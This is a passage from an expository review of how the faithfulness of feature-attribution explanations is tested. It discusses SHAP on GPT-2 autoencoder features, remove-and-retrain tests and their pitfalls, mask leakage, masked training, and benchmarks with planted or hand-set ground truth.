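Other researchers have looked for a single best metric. Some compare metrics by how often they rank faithful explanations above random ones, and one system combines ten metrics to train an explainer. This research is useful for finding bad tests, since a metric that can't separate a reasonable explanation from a random one is useless. The replacement image from Picard and colleagues could also improve almost any deletion test. But Shanklin and colleagues have the better argument about choosing a single metric, because this research can't decide between comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the three-feature model, where each gives the exact answer to a different question.

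Their own case also shows that an explanation's intended use doesn't settle every choice. The purpose of a credit notice narrows the choice of reference but doesn't determine how to treat joint effects, and they leave the choice of assessment and aggregation to future work. A lender that may choose its test after seeing the results can also pick whichever one makes its explanations look best. Writing down the question and the test before running anything would prevent the worst of this.

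The intended use often gives fairly clear guidance on which test to choose. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. False positives are harmful to the applicant, who needs the output to change after acting on a listed feature. The scientist can weed out false positives but may never notice a feature that the explanation left out. A test that removes the listed features therefore suits the applicant, while the scientist is better served by one that perturbs the unlisted features, because a large change in the output shows that something is missing.

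### SHAP on a language model's internal features

The difference between the size of an effect and its direction matters in a recent test by Xie and Al-Moubayed, who intervened inside a language model instead of altering its text. Their setup has four parts:

1. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence from a film review.
2. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, translates the activity in GPT-2's layer 7 into 32,768 features, most of which are inactive for any given sentence.
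3. A small classifier predicts from these features whether the sentence is positive or negative, and SHAP gives each feature a score for its part in that prediction.
4. Xie and Al-Moubayed increase one feature's activity, translate the result back into GPT-2, and record how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

They did this for 116 features that were active fairly often and that the linear version of the classifier used. If SHAP tracks importance, features with large scores should have large effects, regardless of sign. If it tracks direction, features with positive scores should push GPT-2 towards "wonderful". The table gives Spearman correlations across the 116 features, using SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

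| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Classifier's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |

SHAP values only weakly reflected how important each feature was, and they did not reflect the direction of its effect. On the neural network, the attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly take this as a warning against treating agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness.

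The failure on direction probably says more about averaging than about SHAP. For a linear classifier, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's average activity in the 2,000 test sentences, and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ only by chance. The sign of $\Phi_j$ is then the sign of the weight multiplied by what is close to a coin toss. The weight itself had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, so the classifier did contain information about direction, and averaging destroyed it. The same cancellation should affect the neural network.

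SHAP values for single sentences were somewhat better than the averaged scores at showing which way a feature pushes the model, but still poor. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features in 100 sentences, looking only at those active in each sentence. The average correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

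Even the result on importance is fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, the average correlations for SHAP were 0.26 and 0.19, but no single association remained significant after the pooled correction. With only 20 features per draw, the test can easily miss a modest correlation. In addition, SHAP explained the small classifier, but the measured effects were in GPT-2. A perfect explanation of the classifier could therefore fail this test if GPT-2 used the features differently.

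Xie and Al-Moubayed also checked whether the setup could detect a change they had made themselves. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either added a short clause with a sentiment word or deleted the only sentiment word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at picking out the features whose activity had changed after an addition, but only 0.52 after a deletion. They suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features, none of which stands out.

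## Retraining on the features ranked highest, or without them

Retraining tests deal with off-distribution inputs by training a new model on pictures that already have pixels missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Because the new model was trained on pictures with gaps, if it still does badly, the missing pixels probably contained useful information.

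### The procedure

For a set of photographs, ROAR has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original images, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring fraction $t$ of the pixels with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new model of the same type on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
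4. Repeat step 3 several times and average the results, because two training runs never give exactly the same model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other values of $t$, and run the same procedure with a random ranking of the pixels.

Let $f_{t,s}$ be the model from training run $s$, out of $n$ runs, at removal fraction $t$. Then

$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \text{accuracy of } f_{t,s} \text{ on the altered test images}$$

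Lower accuracy after retraining is better in ROAR, and a useful attribution should at least produce lower accuracy than a random ranking does. Keep and retrain (KAR) does the reverse, keeping the highest-scoring fraction of features and replacing the rest, so higher accuracy is better.

The procedure takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, both removing and keeping five different fractions of the pixels, which required 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Scoring the pixels adds to the computation, since ROAR needs scores for the training images as well as the test images. One of the 18 methods averages 15 noisy runs of Integrated Gradients with 25 steps each, so scoring the 1.33 million images of ImageNet takes about half a billion gradient calculations.

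Sarpong and Commey note that the computation required has limited retraining tests to small experiments, but they still consider ROAR one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for off-distribution inputs. It does control for them fairly well, though it is much less clear whether it then measures faithfulness.

### Results on artificial data and on photographs

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four are informative:

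$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for twelve of the features, so those twelve do not depend on $z$. The number $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, in proportions given by $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise for each feature.

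Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. A fixed least-squares model lost accuracy quickly, as if the ranking were good. Retrained models lost no accuracy until all twelve, 75% of the features, were gone. They conclude that ROAR is far better for recognising a bad ranking.

Another reading of this experiment is that both results are reasonable, because removing features from the fixed model tests what that model uses, while ROAR tests what the data contain. The twelve features and the four informative ones all contain the shared noise $\eta$, so a least-squares model can use the twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. Their weights are therefore generally not zero, and removing them hurts the fixed model because it uses them. A retrained model can manage without them because it can cancel most of the shared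 noise by combining the four informative features.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 and photographs from ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). The network's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered pictures. This result is the strongest evidence for retraining, and a strong reason to doubt any deletion test that compares accuracies at high removal fractions without retraining.

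The comparison of attribution methods was more surprising:

| Method | Result compared with random removal |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation | Worse on all three datasets at every fraction |
| SmoothGrad | Worse, and often worse than a single map |
| The three basic methods with squared scores | Slightly better |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Much better |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores for several noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes the variance of those scores, so the two give the same map when the average score is zero.

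The basic methods also did no better than an edge filter, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network. The same methods had seemed to work when tested without retraining.

The keep-and-retrain test barely separated the methods. Hooker and colleagues suggest that it is easier to find features worth keeping than those whose removal does the most damage. A simpler reason may also be that random selection already does well. Retraining on a random tenth of the pixels gives 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for the complete picture, so even a perfect choice of pixels is unlikely to beat a random one by more than about 13 points.

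An explanation can get a bad ROAR score for several reasons besides being wrong, and some of them affect explanations that are exactly right. The ROAR results therefore don't prove that the gradient and Integrated Gradients are worse than guessing, even though that is what they would mean if taken at face value.

### Two copies of the same signal

Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the label, and $x_3$ is noise. A model predicts the label from $x_1$ alone and is always right. The correct explanation of this model gives all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$ or $x_3$.

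| Features available to the new model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 100% |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 100% |
| $x_1$ only | 100% |
| $x_2$ only | 100% |
| $x_3$ only | 50% |

ROAR removes $x_1$, the top feature of the correct explanation, and trains a new model. The new model uses $x_2$ and is still right every time, so accuracy doesn't change and the correct explanation fails the test. A false explanation that gives all the credit to $x_2$ passes keep and retrain, because the model retrained with $x_2$ is also right every time.

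Both tests measured how much information about the label certain columns contain, using a retrained model instead of the one being explained. This was true even though the training went correctly and no input was off-distribution. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the scores, and that accuracy may not drop until a whole set of redundant features is removed. To address this, they test many removal fractions and look for a sudden drop.

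The correct explanation gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ the same score of zero, so which of them is removed second is random. After two removals, the expected accuracy is 75%. The false explanation that ranks $x_2$ first has the same accuracy curve, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ are then tied. Retraining therefore can't distinguish the two explanations at any removal fraction.

Hooker and colleagues give better advice for models that explicitly select features, such as a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They recommend hiding the inputs that the model ignores before retraining. In the example, if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are hidden from the start, removing $x_1$ lowers accuracy to 50%, and the correct explanation passes. But the tester must know which inputs the model ignores, and for a deep network that is much of what the tester wanted to learn from the attribution.

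Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, state the hidden assumption in general terms. Let $N$ be all the features, $S$ the ones that matter most to the model, and $\tilde{I}$ the information that features carry about the label $y$ after the alteration. ROAR expects

$$\tilde{I}(N \setminus S;\, y) \approx 0$$

The assumption is that removing the features the model relies on most leaves nothing useful for prediction. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards a model for predicting well and doesn't require it to use every feature that could help.

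Exact redundancy is also common in real tables. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for tabular data, uses ROAR on the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is high. The table has 104 columns because each category, such as a marital status, gets its own yes-or-no column. Each person has exactly one "yes" in each group of columns, so if the test removes the "married" column, a new model can work out the missing value from the other marital-status columns.

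The same experiments include a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, which has a different problem. The original model was right for 77.4% of the test customers, but roughly 78% of the customers in this dataset did not default, so a model that ignores every column and always predicts "no default" does about as well. Accuracy can therefore hardly fall, whichever columns the test removes. A measure that uses the predicted probabilities would be more informative here.

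### Features with negative scores

Redundancy can explain why a good attribution does no better than random removal, but it is harder to explain why one would do worse. Cai and colleagues trace much of the worse performance to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with large negative scores, which often carry a lot of information, stay in the input until the end.

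Suppose a network sorts photographs into many classes, including huskies and wolves, and grey fur is evidence for both but stronger evidence for a wolf. In a picture of a husky, the fur then gets a negative score for the class "husky". ROAR deletes whatever favoured "husky" and leaves the fur. The new model's husky pictures still contain plenty of grey fur, which it can use to tell them from cats and cars. According to a theorem by Cai and colleagues, the alteration makes such shared features more informative about the class.

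A feature can get a negative score even if it directly supports the class. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose that without the fur, husky and wolf both have a logit of 0, so each has a probability of 50%. The fur adds 0.5 to the husky logit and 2 to the wolf logit. The husky's probability is now

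$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{2}} \approx 0.18$$

The fur raised the husky's logit but lowered its probability. An accurate attribution of the probability must therefore give the fur a negative score, even though it is part of the animal the network is supposed to recognise.

The simplest repair is to remove features in order of the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Cai and colleagues call this |ROAR|. In one example, they removed 90% of the features according to Integrated Gradients. With the ordinary ROAR order, the retrained model still did fairly well, which made Integrated Gradients look worse than a random ranking. Keeping the top tenth instead gave an accuracy more than 20% higher. With |ROAR|, accuracy was lower than in either case and 6% below random removal, so Integrated Gradients looked better than a random ranking.

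The older experiment fits this account. When each pixel has a single score, ranking by the square is the same as ranking by absolute value. Squaring moved the three basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested from below the random ranking to slightly above it, so the signs probably explain why they had been below it. The much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad need another explanation.

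Accounting for sign does not solve the problem of redundant features. In the example with two copies of the label, |ROAR| still removes $x_1$, and the retrained model has an accuracy of 100%. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top features and retrain. They consider it more reasonable to test whether the method found features that influence the model than whether it found everything relevant to the task. Their test avoids penalizing the correct explanation, but it also passes the false one that ranks $x_2$ highest, since $x_2$ alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

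### When the pattern of gaps gives away the label

In a retraining test, the new model can learn from the positions of the removed features as well as from the features that remain. Those positions can depend on the class the original model predicted, because an attribution method computes its scores from that model's prediction.

In an extreme case, a selector can encode the original model's prediction in its choice of pixels. It might keep only the top-left corner of a picture when the model predicts "cat" and only the bottom-right corner when it predicts "dog", even though both corners show nothing but background. Keep and retrain trains a new model on the visible corners. This model soon learns which corner goes with which label and becomes as accurate as the original, so the test gives an excellent score to an explanation that selects only background.

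Retraining without the highest-ranked features has the opposite problem, because it can penalize an accurate explanation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A sensible attribution marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained model can still infer the class from the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score.

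Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the altered picture. $I$ stands for mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, here in bits:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information that one cannot recover from the altered picture, and it cancels some of the second.

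In the left-or-right task, the two classes are equally likely, so the class label contains 1 bit of information, and the background carries no information about it. If the blank is visible, the terms are $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, and the new model can be right every time. If the tester could fill the blank so well that nobody could tell where it had been, the terms for the same explanation would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and the model could only guess.

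Rong and colleagues tested whether real attributions leak in this way by training a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They report significant leakage for popular methods. They also credit Jethani and colleagues (2021) with a similar finding about networks that learn to produce explanations in one step. Such a network can learn to encode its prediction in the choice of features, much as the corner selector does.

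Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define the problem generally. A selection encodes the label if knowing which features were selected adds information about the label beyond what their values give. With the corner selector, all the information comes from which corner it chooses, and none from the corner's colour. An honest selection can also meet this definition, as in the left-or-right task, so encoding doesn't prove that a method is useless. But when a selection encodes the label, the retrained model's accuracy isn't a reliable measure of the information in the selected features' values.

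With tabular data, it is easy to keep the mask from revealing anything about a particular row. *AGOP-IxG* averages the scores over all training rows and removes the same columns from every row, so the mask is constant. However, the test then measures only the global ranking, so a method with good local scores and a poor average would fail.

### Filling the gaps better

For images, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours and add a little noise, to make the gaps hard to see. They call this test ROAD, for "remove and debias". With this fill, they find that retraining makes no significant difference to the results, so ROAD skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), they report a time of 43 seconds instead of 100 minutes.

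They also show that the fill makes the test more consistent. The earlier version compares plain Integrated Gradients with two variants that average over noisy copies. When the test removed the most relevant pixels first, plain Integrated Gradients ranked first and its SmoothGrad variant last. When it removed the least relevant pixels first, the SmoothGrad variant came first. With the new fill, both orders gave the same ranking, so a researcher can no longer pick the order that favours a preferred method.

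Consistent results can still be wrong, and a better fill worsens the problem of redundant features. In the example with two copies of the label, the best estimate of a missing $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which is the same number. A careful fill would put back exactly what the test removed, and even the original model would still predict perfectly. Park and colleagues have proposed filling gaps with a generative model, which carries the same risk. Cai and colleagues object that a generative model also takes away precise control over the alteration. They add that many attributions are relative to a baseline, so a test that fills the gaps with something other than that baseline no longer tests the comparison on which the scores are based.

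### Smooth maps and scattered maps

The shape of the removed region also biases the results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of 200 bird species. Both removed pixels at random, without using the picture or the network, but one removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. With 30% of the pixels removed, retrained networks were 73% accurate for scattered pixels and 44% accurate for the rectangle. At the highest fraction tested, the figures were 62% and 5%.

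This is because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can infer a missing pixel from those around it but not what was under a large rectangle. ROAR therefore scores a random rectangle as a far better explanation than random dots, although neither contains any information about the network.

Song and colleagues reasoned that blurring an attribution map should improve its score in the same way. They applied two simple filters to the maps from several methods before running ROAR on three image datasets. The filters used only the map, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, they could not add any information about the network. Scores still improved for most methods, with the largest gains on the bird photographs. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. ROAD showed the same pattern as ROAR, so hiding the gaps does not remove this bias.

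They conclude that less informative attributions can get better scores, contrary to the purpose of the test. The evidence from the filters supports this less strongly than it appears to, because if the original maps were noisy, blurring may have made some of them more accurate, even though it discards information in the technical sense. That explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangles, which show that the bias is large.

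This changes how to interpret the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. The two methods may have found the objects because the network relies on them, but a method that removes connected regions would have an advantage even if it chose the wrong ones, and the experiment had no control for this. Random patches of similar size and shape would be a fairer baseline than random dots for a map made of solid patches.

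Researchers still use ROAR as evidence for new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, its method produces the steepest loss of accuracy of those compared, with accuracy falling to about 30% when half of the pixels are removed. The paper presents this as showing that its method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The result may well reflect a better method, but to support that conclusion one would want to see results for the rival maps after blurring them to the same smoothness, and to know how accurately a network can classify the pictures from the masks alone.

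### Ranking again after each removal, and retraining less

Recursive ROAR, which Andreas Madsen and colleagues developed for text classifiers, addresses redundancy by recomputing the attribution scores after each retraining. The tester removes a small share of the features, trains a new model, applies the attribution method to it, removes the features now ranked highest, and repeats. Once one of two redundant features is gone, the new model has to use the other, and a good attribution method will find it.

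For the two copies of the label and the noise feature, the expected accuracies are:

| Ranking | One feature removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores for the original model | 100% | 75% |
| Correct scores, computed again after each removal | 100% | 50% |
| Random | 100% | 83% |

Recursive ROAR separates the correct scores from random ones more clearly than a single ranking does. However, a method that wrongly attributes the original model's output to $x_2$ can still get the same result as a correct one. The test removes $x_2$, the new model uses $x_1$, the method finds $x_1$, and accuracy drops to 50% after two removals. The recursive version is best understood as a test of an attribution method over a series of models. It can't show that the explanation of the first model is correct, and that model is usually the one people want to use.

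Cai and colleagues instead retrain as little as possible. They keep the top features, start from the original model rather than random weights, and adjust only its last layer, which uses the network's internal representation to choose a class. With 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

Freezing the other layers also makes the test depend on the model being explained. Suppose the frozen layers pass on $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. If the test keeps only $x_1$, the last layer receives all the information required and accuracy is 100%. If it keeps only $x_2$, the last layer receives nothing useful and accuracy is 50%. The test therefore passes the correct explanation and fails the false one, which neither ROAR nor full keep and retrain does.

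The frozen layers were still not trained on pictures with most of their pixels missing, and if they respond to such pictures in odd ways, a new last layer can correct only part of the problem. Cai and colleagues expect those layers to remain at least partly effective as long as the picture keeps its most relevant parts. That is plausible for moderate removals but less so when 90% of the picture is gone. In general, a test that lets the model adapt more freely is less affected by off-distribution inputs, but its result also depends less on the original model.

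### Models that learn to accept missing inputs

Training the model from the beginning on inputs with missing parts avoids this trade-off. The tester can then remove features from the inputs without retraining, because the model has already been trained on similar inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is trained to recover hidden tokens (words or parts of words), whereas most language models are trained to predict the next token. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask token with that probability, so some texts have only a few tokens hidden and others have almost all of them hidden.

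The importance of input token $i$ for an output token $y$ is then

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's logit for $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token $i$ masked. The formula is ordinary occlusion. What has changed is the meaning of the mask, which the model has learned to treat as "no information here".

Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to have both "agreement" and "validity". Agreement means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity means that the model's training covered that kind of intervention. Ordinary occlusion with zeros or random tokens does not meet the validity requirement. Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work from 2024 with achieving validity by fine-tuning a finished model on masked texts, and they extend this approach to the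 main training phase.

Masked training also prevents the leak described above if the masks are random. A model trained only on random gaps cannot learn that a gap in one corner means "cat" and a gap in another means "dog", so it has to classify each selection of features from the visible values.

Redundancy is still a problem here. If a review contains the word "dull" twice and either occurrence is enough for the model to predict a low rating, both occurrences get a score of 0, like the redundant pair in the earlier three-feature model. These scores are valid, but they fail on agreement when someone masks both occurrences together.

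A missing token will also get a low score if the model can infer it from the context. For example, a model trained to fill gaps can easily fill in "York" in "New ___ City". The score then measures what the token adds to the rest of the text, which is close to the conditional version of Shapley values in the thermometer example.

Masked training changes the model as well as the test. A model trained with $x_1$ hidden in some examples can reduce its error on them by using $x_2$, a copy of $x_1$. It will probably end up using both features, whereas the original model relied on $x_1$ alone. This may be desirable, since the new model is more robust to a missing sensor. But an explanation of the new model can't show how an existing credit model or a deployed language model works.

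The loss in performance seems moderate so far. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company that built the model reported this comparison, which doesn't isolate the effect of masking because the design also includes a layer of human-readable concepts.

### Fine-particle pollution in Seoul

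Outside machine-learning research, scientists mostly retrain on selected features to get a simpler model that works as well. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the contribution of input parameters to an artificial intelligence PM2.5 forecast*, studied a recurrent network that forecasts PM2.5 (particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across) in the air around Seoul. The network works with predictions from a conventional air-quality model and had already made the forecasts significantly more accurate, but it was hard to tell which inputs it relied on.

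They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to forecasts in six-hour steps for the winters from 2015 to 2021 and reported three main results:

- Relevance was concentrated in time. For forecasts one day ahead, about 80% of the total came from the last 12 to 30 hours before the target time. For two days ahead, a similar share came from the last 24 to 42 hours.
- The order of the input variables differed from their order by correlation with measured PM2.5, which was how the developers had originally chosen them.
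- After retraining on a subset of variables with high relevance, the network forecast about as well as it had with the full set.

Higgs and colleagues describe the study as retraining a model on the small set of time steps and variables that held about 80% of the relevance. Kim and colleagues present these as separate findings. The recent time steps held about 80% of the relevance, and the retraining used the high-relevance variables. The study is therefore not evidence that inputs holding 80% of the relevance are enough for full skill.

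Retraining is nearly enough to justify the result as feature selection, because the goal was a network with fewer inputs and similar skill, and retraining measures that. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the relevance scores were faithful or whether another subset would have worked too. A forecasting centre would only need to check that the smaller network also performs well in winters not used to choose the variables or train the network.

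The result is much weaker as validation of the relevance scores, because air-quality variables are strongly related to one another. For example, a network might use one variable from each of five pairs, where both members of a pair carry the same information. A new network could reach full skill with any subset that has one member of each pair. There are $2^5 = 32$ such subsets, and only one consists of the variables that the original network used, so an attribution method could pass the test by selecting any of the other 31.

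Higgs and colleagues likewise warn that a selection of variables can retain skill without reflecting the correct mechanisms, especially if the discarded variables correlate with those that remain. Retained skill shows that the chosen inputs are sufficient, but Higgs and colleagues go too far when they write that it confirms which inputs are necessary. In the ten-variable example, no single variable is necessary, because its partner can always replace it.

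Comparing with other subsets of the same size would make the experiment a better test of the scores. If variables chosen by relevance gave clearly better forecasts than both random ones and those with the highest correlations, the scores would contain information that correlations lack. Even then, the comparison would show only which variables help to forecast PM2.5. Finding out which ones the original network uses would require altering that network's inputs. A variable that both networks can do without may still be a cause of the pollution.

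## Tests in which the right answer is known

Kim and colleagues could not check their relevance scores directly, because nobody knew which variables the Seoul network used. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a test whose answer they know in advance. They can plant a feature that an accurate model has to use, set a network's weights by hand, or generate the data from a rule.

### Planting a feature in photographs

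Adding a clue to the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, and most of the cancer cases come from that centre. A model may use the timestamp, but it may instead diagnose from the tissue, and then an attribution that ignores the timestamp is correct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports this flaw in an earlier benchmark, where the background of each photograph matched its class (dog or bird). A model trained on those photographs was highly accurate when it saw only the background or only the animal. The benchmark's claim that a correct explanation marks only the background was therefore unfounded.

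Their own procedure makes the original content useless to the model:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter part of every photograph whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network on the result.
4. Measure how much of the attribution falls on the altered region.

A network that looks only at the birds has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$. With $r = 0.5$ the new labels are coin tosses, so a network that gets more than 95% of 200 test photographs right must be using the alteration. The score is

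$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $F$ contains every pixel that the alteration could affect in any class. If positive photographs had a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network could recognise a negative photograph by its empty top edge, so credit for that edge would be correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the altered region covered 40% of the picture, it placed an average of only 69% of the attribution there, compared with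 40% for a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which makes explanations of negative predictions more likely to mislead. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people most need help with artefacts they can't see.

With $r$ above 0.5, the birds also carry some information, so Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit fairly. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the network is perfect. Accuracy is 50% with no information, 100% with the watermark and at most 80% with the bird alone. The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points gained, so the watermark's share is at least 70%. In general, its share is at least $1.5 - r$. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its scores for the other alterations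 did not. This is limited evidence against SHAP, because the calculation divides up accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP divides up the output for one photograph.

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention classified the reviews with over 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its attention weight was on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone identified the articles almost perfectly. But when the articles in half of each review were unrelated to the label, these models sometimes selected those too.

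### Setting the weights by hand

Even when a feature is planted, there is some doubt about which parts of it the network uses, because a network may recognise a square by its corners and ignore the rest. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge of each picture, although the objects in the centre were also supposed to matter. They therefore set the weights by hand instead of training the network.

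Their main network counts the pixels of several target colours and names the most common one. Its basic part recognises a single whole number $N$, using the function $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The detector for 5 therefore gives $1 - 0 = 1$ when $x = 5$ and $1 - 1 = 0$ when $x = 6$. A colour consists of three numbers (red, green and blue), so a colour detector adds three such results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matches. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small image classifier.

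Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. Pixels of the colour being explained count for it, and pixels of the other target colours count against it, because the network converts the counts into probabilities that sum to 1. If $a_j$ is the attribution of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is its correct value, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

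Precision for all relevant pixels is the same quantity as Attr%. Zhang and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, with a pass mark of 0.5:

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative scores alone | Fail |
| LIME | Segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| LIME | Segments from SAM, a newer segmentation model | Pass |
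| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Actual background colour as baseline | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Positive contributions, smoothed correct answer | Pass |

The same method can pass or fail depending on its settings, so a general verdict on LIME or Integrated Gradients would be misleading. The failures with a black baseline may not be errors about the network. In one version, Zhang and colleagues added channels that react to every colour, including black, except the target colours and the dark grey background, to imitate a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. Relative to a black picture, the grey background affects this version's output, so an attribution that credits the background is correct for that baseline.

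The two versions also provide a rare opportunity to check the perturbation tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by their F1 scores for positive contributions and by three perturbation tests, then correlated the rankings:

| Perturbation test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
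| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

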